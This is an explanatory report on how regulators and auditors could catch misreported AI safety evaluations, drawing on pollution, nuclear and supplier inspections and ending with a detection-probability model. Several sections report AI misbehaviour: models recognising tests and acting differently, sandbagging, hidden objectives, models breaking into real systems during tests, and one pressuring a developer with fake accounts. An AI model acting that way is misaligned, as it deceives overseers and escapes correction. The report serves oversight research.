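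The EPA penalises counties that exceed the limit, so local governments as well as factories have a reason to respond to the monitoring schedule. Many cities issue public warnings on bad days and ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored day, so the schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. The warnings are legal and probably improve the air that day, but they also make the official record less representative.

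This is strong evidence that a known schedule changes behaviour, just as the official test cycle changed how Volkswagen's software behaved. It does not show what share of violations the schedule hid, because Zou measured pollution around the monitors and did not count the counties that would have failed if the schedule had been secret.

More frequent monitoring may solve much of the problem. Around sites that monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. A random schedule would be another solution, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one costs more to administer.

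Random dates would not help where the local government can turn the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had issued alerts forecasting bad air. They studied more than 1,300 US monitors and found clusters with this suspicious pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator that looked only at the recorded readings would not see the pattern, so it also has to check why readings are missing.

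### When surprise is worth its cost

The Gujarat trial allows a rough comparison of the effects of advance notice and auditor independence. Auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could have run its pollution controls just for the day. Even an honest auditor would then have recorded less pollution than the surprise measurement found. But this gap was only 5 points under the new system, where plants had at least as much reason to clean up for the visit. Preparation by the plants therefore probably explains only a small part of the 29-point gap under the old system, and false reporting by auditors explains most of it.

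The balance could be different for other violations. A factory can't replace its pollution controls overnight, but it can hide a document in minutes.

Surprise and announced inspections of drug factories are harder to compare, because a regulator may save its surprise visits for factories it already suspects. If 40% of surprise visits and 20% of announced visits turned up serious violations, the difference could be due to the surprise, the choice of factories or both. The regulator could isolate the effect of surprise by choosing at random which factories get notice and sending the same inspectors to all of them.

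During a surprise inspection, the person who understands a production process may be away, and nobody else may be able to explain an unusual result. This mattered little in Gujarat, where the colleges only had to sample smoke and waste water, but it matters more when an inspection depends on interviews or complicated records. In such cases, an inspector could announce the date but not which records or samples they will ask for, so that the right staff are present but cannot prepare every answer.

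### How much does the inspector's skill matter?

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, developed an earlier version of the method he later used on tax audits. He used data from more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study whether plants with many recorded violations were less safe or had better inspectors.

His main model treats violations as events that occur at random around an average rate, which depends on the plant. The inspector then finds some fraction of them. In its simplest form:

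expected violations found = violations per month × months since the last inspection × inspector's find rate

As with the tax examiners, comparing inspectors shows who finds more, while comparing one inspector's results at different plants shows which plants violate more.

Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. Suppose a plant starts with no violations, develops four between inspections and fixes only those that inspectors find. Inspector A finds 75% of the violations present and inspector B finds 25%. The average results depend on who goes first:

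| Order of visits | Found on first visit | Left unfixed | Present on second visit | Found on second visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| B, then A | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5.25 |

The second inspection finds more than four times as many violations in one case as in the other, although the plant behaved the same in both. Someone who ignored the order of visits might conclude that the plant had deteriorated after B's visit. The order can also help estimate the find rates. A finds 3 violations when starting from zero and 5.25 after B, and the extra 2.25 must be violations that B missed.

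Without such information, the level of the find rates may again depend on the model's assumptions. Cohen (2007), in *Gains, Claims and Pains*, a thesis on workplace safety inspections, works out when it is possible to separate detection from compliance, and lists exponential functions among the cases where this fails. Suppose the violation rate is e^(a + bx), where x describes the plant, and the find rate is e^(c + dz), where z describes the inspector. Multiplying them gives:

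expected violations found = e^(a + c + bx + dz)

The data can be used to estimate b and d, which measure differences among plants and among inspectors. But they give only the sum of a and c, so the average violation rate and the average find rate remain unknown.

Reactors offer a check that tax returns lack, because a violation that an inspector misses may later contribute to an abnormal occurrence, an event serious enough to be recorded. Feinstein therefore also studied how undetected violations were related to these events.

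Short and colleagues cite his study among those showing that government inspectors differ significantly in how they apply the same rules. GAO reported that the NRC found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986. Such a total would be hard to interpret if the nuclear inspectors differed as much as the tax examiners he studied later.

### Training, experience and familiarity

The supplier audits give a better idea of why some inspectors report more violations than others. Short and colleagues found that teams reported fewer violations if they were less experienced, less trained or all male, or if a team member had audited the factory before. One large auditing company did all the audits, so differences between companies cannot explain the results.

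The reasons are less clear. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn tricks with experience, such as how to recognise that a factory uses child labour when no children are present. But the company did not assign its auditors at random, and it may have sent its best teams to the factories where it expected the most problems. The number of violations in a report is also an imperfect measure of skill. Earlier research suggests that new government inspectors tend to report everything, while experienced ones may deliberately overlook a minor violation.

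Even serious, visible violations can go unreported. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions weeks earlier. They might have missed the hazards, ignored them or visited when the exits were open. Better training would help only if they had missed the hazards.

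The result for returning auditors supports rotating them. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors recheck the problems they noticed before and may become too friendly with the factory's managers. The factory may also have fixed the problems reported last time, but that would leave fewer problems for a new auditor to find too.

Rotation has a drawback, though, because a new inspector has to learn how the site works. The NRC has accepted the risk of familiarity in return for detailed knowledge. It has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and its guidance describes at least two at each plant, who visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch them work every day. A GAO review of the rotation of these resident inspectors considered, among other issues, its effect on recruitment and the effect on safety of moving several inspectors within a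 short time. Evaluators embedded in AI companies face a similar choice between knowing a company well and staying independent of it.

Regulators do not have to rotate inspectors quickly. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as in financial auditing. Where two inspectors share a site, a regulator can replace them one at a time so that the newcomer works with someone who knows the plant.

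## What can an outside inspector check in a developer's AI evaluations?

An inspector who has only a developer's published documents can check few of its claims. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury judged 21% of 61 public claims by 12 model developers to be directly verifiable. An inspector with the test records and the model could check far more, and would probably expose altered scores. The inspector would have much more trouble finding a test that the developer ran and never mentioned, or proving that the developer barely tried to draw out a dangerous ability.

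The 21% is a share of claims, and an unverifiable claim may well be true. Most of the other claims failed because the wording was ambiguous, the test description was incomplete, or outsiders lacked access to what they needed to repeat the test. The study was a proof of concept with its own scoring scheme, so different criteria could give a different share.

### How a developer tests a model and reports the result

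Many leading developers have a safety framework that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether they reduce the risk enough.

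Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can solve at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. Engineers take a version of the model that does not refuse such requests, connect it to tools and write its instructions. The model attempts each task, and a program saves a transcript and marks the task as solved or failed. The model solves 46 tasks, so the developer reports a score of 46%, which is below the threshold, and releases the model.

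That score depends on choices that a short report may leave out. With ten attempts at each task instead of one, the same model might solve 63. A longer time limit or better tools could also raise the score. None of these choices is dishonest in itself, but a reader who does not know them cannot tell how close the model is to being dangerous.

### How a result can mislead, and what would expose it

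A developer could misreport an evaluation in several ways, and each leaves different evidence:

| Form of misreporting | Example | Record or re-test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered results | The model solved 56 tasks, but the report gives 46 | The original transcripts, scored again |
| Selective reporting | Three runs gave 46, 53 and 55, but the report mentions only the first | A complete log of runs, compared with records of computer use |
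| Different model version | The developer tested a weaker version than the one it released | A digital fingerprint of each version, or the same test on the released model |
| Undisclosed training on the test | The model practised on the questions of a published safety test | A search of the training data, or new questions of equal difficulty |
| Weak elicitation (effort to draw out an ability) | The model got one short attempt with poor tools | The test settings, and an independent attempt with better tools and extra training |
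| Omitted failures | The model broke into a real computer system, but the report leaves this out | Incident records, raw transcripts and staff interviews |

The original transcripts are better evidence of altered results than a new test, because models do not give the same answer every time. If a model had a 46% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, two honest runs would differ by more than 14 tasks about once in 20 times. A score of 56 on a second run would therefore prove nothing. Scoring the original transcripts again would show exactly how many tasks the model had solved, though the inspector would still have to check that the transcripts were genuine and complete.

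Selective reporting is harder to find because an inspector can repeat only the tests they know about. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends compute accounting, which tracks what a company used its computing power for. Unexplained use may point to something the company did not disclose. The paper acknowledges that this is technically difficult, and it is likely to work better for hidden training than for hidden tests, because a test usually needs far less computing power.

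Weak elicitation may leave no false record, because the developer did run the test and the model did score 46%. An inspector could compare the test with the developer's other tests. If the developer gave the model ten attempts when advertising its programming skills but only one in the safety test, the inspector would have reason to ask why. But a small safety team short of time could produce the same pattern without meaning to mislead anyone.

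These reports can also contain honest errors. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) found one when it reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had surveyed staff on how they used a model, and its summary counted one missing answer as negative. Even without this error, METR considered the survey weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

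Anthropic discovered a more serious omission while collecting transcripts for METR. In July 2026 the company had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

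Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is only weak evidence that no other equally severe incidents exist. A search that caught half of all such incidents would still catch all four known ones about one time in 16, and the company already knew what those four looked like.

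### The dispute over Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score ranked second. Meta noted in its announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which people could not download. After users complained, LMArena tested the public version, which ranked 32nd.

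LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta replied that it experiments with all types of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

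A simple re-test exposed the difference between versions within about a week. It could not settle the rumour about test questions, because only someone with access to the training data could check whether it contained them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the study, but publishing only the best score from many variants does inflate that score. If 27 equally good variants each had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. The published score would be genuine, so an inspector would need to see the other 26 scores to detect the problem.

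### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to recognise emissions tests. The developer may then publish a misleading result in good faith.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured this effect in a project with OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), when researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the o3 model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks in a reverse experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

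Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to find out whether it recognizes a test. In Anthropic's tests of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the written reasoning mentioned a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that examine the model's internal activity found signs of test recognition 6.5% of the time. An inspector who can only send the model questions and read its answers cannot use such tools. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should get the same access as the company's own testers. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but its experiment does depend on access that the public does not have.

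Even well-informed evaluators can disagree about why a model behaves well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether this was due to better training or to the models recognising the test.

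A developer misreports an evaluation if it knows that its model recognises tests and omits this from a report that relies on the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. An inspector could compare a statement like this with the measurements made by the company's own researchers.

### Searching models for planted faults

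*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a fault deliberately trained into a model. The researchers trained the model to pursue whatever the automated graders used in training would score highly, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams then looked for the fault without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data all found it. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the fault.

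In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute report a harder exercise. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team could question the models, examine their internal activity and train them further, but could not reliably tell which ones did so. Questioning failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, which led to false alarms.

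Both exercises suggest that access matters a great deal, and the second suggests that even full access may not be enough. They involved too few models and teams to give a general detection rate. The teams were also looking for a fault in a model, and no company was trying to hide records from them.

### What each level of audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can establish:

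| Level | Typical audit | Can detect | Cannot rule out | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, with questions to the model and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Several months, with internal records, samples of test logs and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results and careless safety work in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
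| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

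At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, for example by repeating a sample of the company's tests and confirming that the model they examined is the one the public uses. But they still assume that the company is not deceiving them, so they could catch a company that carelessly picked its best results but would probably miss one that hid unfavourable runs.

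In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by mid-year, and thought AAL-3 was possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. The levels are expert judgements about what audits should be able to do, and nobody has measured the find rate at any of them. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which do this kind of work.

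Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should also assume the worst and reflect that in their conclusions, as financial auditors may do. This would help with selective reporting because a company could no longer gain by withholding an unfavourable log, but it works only if the auditors know that the log exists.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

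METR has reviewed several risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. For its review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, and it asked the company more than two dozen questions.

METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI doing research by itself. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

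METR's view of Anthropic's August 2026 report was similarly split. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

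Part of this disagreement came from withheld material. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the public version leaves out. Even a careful reader of that version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, with no way of knowing it. The omissions do not make the public report false, since a company can have good reasons to withhold details of its security.

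METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but this kind of review would not reveal whether someone had altered a score before it reached the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

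METR had much more access for two assessments it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning either. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In its own August report, Anthropic also fully redacted an incident that Claude, in a review of the report, had judged among the most informative about the models' alignment,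 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. Chaudhury's result supports her point about vagueness, but the November redactions show how hard it will be to publish the evidence.

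### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can disclose that there was a redaction and whether its findings depend on the redacted material.

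Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. An agreed scope does not meet AAL-3, which requires authority to examine anything. A developer trying to hide a bad result would want to keep it outside the scope.

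Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them.

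The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank cannot send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decides how long it stays. Factories in Gujarat similarly chose their own pollution auditors before the trial there. METR's published criticism shows it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but not that it would keep its access after a seriously damaging finding. Still, evaluators who work inside a company can come across records they would not have known to request.

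### Who may check, and what the law requires

As of December 2026, most of the legal powers to check AI evaluations are new or have not yet taken effect:

| Rule | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No required audit, but the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No required audit, but the attorney general can sue |
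| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Companies hire outside auditors |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk or how the developer manages it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

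The ban covers only catastrophic risk, so an inflated score for programming or conversation, such as Llama 4's, would normally fall outside it, although general laws against deceptive advertising might apply. It also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer that was misled because its model recognised a test would probably be exempt, and one accused of weak elicitation could argue that it had made an honest effort.

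New York's law also allows fines for false statements and missing reports, up to $1 million for a first violation. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

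The European Commission has the broadest powers to investigate. It can order a developer to hand over documents, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the developer supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is stricter about the tests. Signatories must evaluate models with high scientific rigour and minimise the risk that a model underperforms on purpose. Weak elicitation could therefore breach the code even if every number in the report was true. The code also normally requires independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find qualified ones. It is more flexible about who checks the company's wider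 risk management. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) points out that a signatory must make someone responsible for checking this and reporting to its board, but may choose either an insider or an outsider.

In the White House accord, companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

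Employees may be the only people who know that a test was left out of the files or that testers were told not to try too hard. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a violation of the law or a serious danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But this protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers. In the EU, general whistleblower protection has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, and people can also report anonymously to the Commission's AI Office.

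## How likely is a regulator to catch a misreported AI evaluation?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate or forecast of how likely a regulator is to catch a misreported AI evaluation, so the probabilities in the worked cases below are illustrative. In those cases, someone catches a false score for a released model 35% of the time and a hidden internal result 19% of the time. The second figure would rise to about 50% if inspectors examined every developer and nearly always obtained the records they needed.

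### The nearest published figures

The closest published model is in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), though it deals with a different kind of fault from a misreported evaluation. It covers audits of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander multiply the chance that an auditor catches a fault by the chance that the auditor reports it. They set the result to zero if someone could have altered the relevant records without leaving a trace.

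In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the results depend heavily on the type of audit. An internal team using an AI auditor from the same model family as the agent catches and reports about 6% of the faults that its records could reveal, and none of the others. An outside firm with another vendor's model and tamper-evident records averages 84%. Neither number is evidence about misreported evaluations, because Ghanem and Al-Bander's inputs are "declared rather than estimated" and the faults are things like a duplicate invoice or an altered log.

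Forecasters have predicted whether AI models will be tested, but not how likely a false report is to be caught. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, 34 people gave a 45% chance that, before 2035, the US will require accredited organisations to test some AI systems for catastrophic risks. Forecasters on the same site gave a 75% chance that a developer will release a frontier model in 2029 without a third-party evaluation. Even if evaluators examine every model, they may miss a false report.

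### Why not average the rates from other fields?

The rates measured in other fields are shares of different things:

| Field | Rate | What it is a share of | Who had to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax audits | About 50% | Unreported money on audited returns | The examiner |
| Offshore accounts | At most 2% to 10% | Owners audited at random before they disclosed an account | The examiner |
| Corporate fraud | At most 33% | Frauds at large US companies | Anyone, within about two years |
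| Pollution audits paid for by the plant | About 35% | Readings above the legal limit | The auditor, who also had to report them |
| Planted items and false applications | 0% to 67% | Violations that testers planted | The guard or official |

The 31% average of 50%, 10% and 33% is not meaningful because the figures don't all measure the same thing. The tax figure is the share of hidden money that auditors find in the cases they audit, so it leaves out everyone they did not audit. If an authority audits 1% of evaders in a year and finds half the money they hid, it detects about 0.5% of all hidden money. The fraud figure, which is an upper bound, already includes cases that employees and journalists exposed, so multiplying it by the inspection rate would make it far too low.

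The offshore figures come from audits of the owner's tax return, which were not designed to find evidence held at a foreign bank. An AI inspector would face a similar problem if a developer withheld a bad result from the files it handed over.

### A model with three routes

Inspection is one way to catch a misreported evaluation. It works only if three things happen within a given period, such as a year:

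- **Coverage:** an inspector examines the developer's work on that evaluation.
- **Access:** the inspector obtains the decisive record, such as a transcript or log that shows the report to be false.
- **Recognition:** the inspector realises what the record shows.

The chance of catching the case by inspection is then:

inspection = coverage × access × recognition

Here access means the chance that an inspector obtains the record during an inspection, and recognition means the chance that the inspector, once they have it, understands it. The product of the two is the find rate on inspection.

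People outside the company may also notice the problem by testing the public model, or an employee may report it. The misreport escapes only if inspection, outside re-testing and insiders all fail:

combined detection = 1 − (1 − inspection) × (1 − re-testing) × (1 − insiders)

This formula assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently of each other.

### Three worked cases

Suppose a developer publishes a false safety score for a model that anyone can use. Inspectors examine half of such cases, obtain the decisive record in 40% of those, and recognise the problem in half of the cases where they obtain it. Inspection therefore catches 10% of cases (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). Outside re-testing catches 20% and insiders report 10%, so the chance that at least one of the three exposes the false score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 35%.

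Now suppose the developer hides a bad result for a model that it uses only internally. Nobody outside can repeat the test, so the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. With full coverage and a 90% chance of access, inspection alone would catch 45% of such cases:

| | False score, released model | Hidden internal result | Hidden result, stronger inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
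| Access | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Recognition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Caught by inspection | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| Caught by outside re-testing | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Reported by insiders | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Combined | 35% | 19% | 50% |

The 35% is close to the estimate for corporate fraud, but this is a coincidence and does not support either number.

Some evidence supports the smaller inputs. If one in three corporate frauds comes to light and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose about 6% of all frauds. Tips of every kind expose about 14%. The 10% input for insiders lies between the two. For re-testing, the nearest figure is the 21% of public claims that Chaudhury judged directly verifiable, although a verifiable claim may still go unchecked. The figures for coverage and access are guesses.

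### Would an inspector recognise a false result?

Researchers have studied recognition more directly than the other inputs, by planting false claims in AI research. In one experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers took 50 claims from each of three AI research systems' reports and altered 25 of them to exaggerate the results. AI auditors then tried to find the altered claims and were scored from 0 to 1, with credit for finding false claims and penalties for false alarms. The best auditor scored 0.965 with a well-organised record of one system's research, but 0.268 with only that system's report.

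The organisation of the record also affected detection. One of the other systems kept its work in an unstructured folder. Its report originally warned that the system had used the same data to choose a model and to test it, and the researchers deleted this warning. All three auditors who checked the report missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. Similar disorder could hide a developer's omission of a caveat, even if the developer destroyed no records.

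*DiscoveryAgent* gave human reviewers an hour to find errors planted in a paper. Four reviewers with only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each. Another four, who also had the research records and an AI auditor to search them, averaged 3.5. The groups were very small, but the difference suggests that access to records helps inspectors much more when they also have good search tools.

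An inspector may also miss a misreported score because the same number appears in the developer's logs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. If a developer reports a score of 46%, an inspector who finds 46% in the logs still has to check that it came from the released model and the stated test.

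Recognition can be much lower when someone distorts the research itself instead of a few claims in the report. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors with full records completely identified planted distortions 17% of the time. Pooling two audits raised their average score, which gave half credit for partial answers, from 21.9% to 33.9%. If recognition were 17%, the stronger inspection in the third case would bring combined detection to 24% instead of 50%.

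### Which input matters most?

The answer depends on how far each input can realistically rise. These changes all start from the hidden internal result with a 19% chance of detection:

| Change | Caught by inspection | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% |
| Coverage rises from 0.5 to 1 | 20% | 28% |
| Recognition rises from 0.5 to 1 | 20% | 28% |
| Access rises from 0.4 to 1 | 25% | 33% |
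| Coverage rises to 1 and access to 0.9 | 45% | 50% |
| Coverage rises to 1, access and recognition to 0.9 | 81% | 83% |
| Insider reports rise from 10% to 30% | 10% | 37% |

Within an inspection, improving access would help most because access starts lowest. Doubling the number of inspectors would achieve little if they could not obtain the decisive record. Once coverage and access are high, recognition becomes the main limit.

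Increasing the rate of insider reports raises the combined chance of detection much more than improving any part of an inspection by the same amount. Raising the insider rate by 10 percentage points adds 9 points to the combined chance, while raising access by 10 points adds about 2. An insider report can expose a misreported evaluation without an inspection, whereas better access helps only if an inspection takes place and the inspector understands the record. However, a regulator can demand access to records but cannot order employees to come forward.

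The chance of detection also depends on how long the regulator has to look. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of an auditor with a 32% chance of catching a deficiency in one yearly audit and a 69% chance over three. By the same rule, a 19% yearly chance of catching the hidden result grows to 47% over three years, provided that each year's failure to catch it is independent of the others. If the result lies in a blind spot, the chance barely grows. If a new model replaces the old one after six months, the chance of catching the misreport while it still matters is only about 10%.

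### What if the routes fail together?

A well-hidden result is likely to escape inspectors, outsiders and most employees alike. The independence assumption then makes the combined chance too high.

Suppose half of the cases of a false score for a released model are impossible to detect, and each route works twice as well on the other half. The average success rates stay at 10%, 20% and 10%, but the combined chance of detection falls from 35% to 31%. If only a quarter of cases are detectable, and each route works four times as well on those, it falls to 23%. At worst, inspectors and insiders catch only cases that re-testing would have caught, and the combined chance is 20%.

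Auditors who use similar AI models are especially likely to miss the same problems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. A regulator that checks a developer's evaluations with the developer's own model may therefore learn very little from a clean result.

One route can also strengthen another. An employee may tell an inspector which log to request, which raises both access and recognition. News about undisclosed incidents can also prompt an investigation. On 30 September 2026 the Washington Post reported that the FTC had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026). The FTC has not disclosed the investigation's scope. Walker (2026), in *AI safety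 fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, notes that the investigation came amid scrutiny of previously secret security incidents.

### Why detection might be higher for AI

There are few leading AI developers, so a regulator could inspect all of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Tax authorities cannot inspect nearly as large a share of taxpayers. But a regulator that inspected every AI developer might still not inspect every evaluation. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered 141,000 transcripts, all from its hacking tests.

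AI tests also leave digital records, and inspectors can easily repeat some of them. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran solutions from coding agents to see whether an offline policy would change any of the original verdicts. The verdict stayed the same for all 281 solutions that the researchers could evaluate. Another 11 could not be reproduced even under the baseline conditions, so a failed re-run is a reason to ask questions but does not prove that a report was false.

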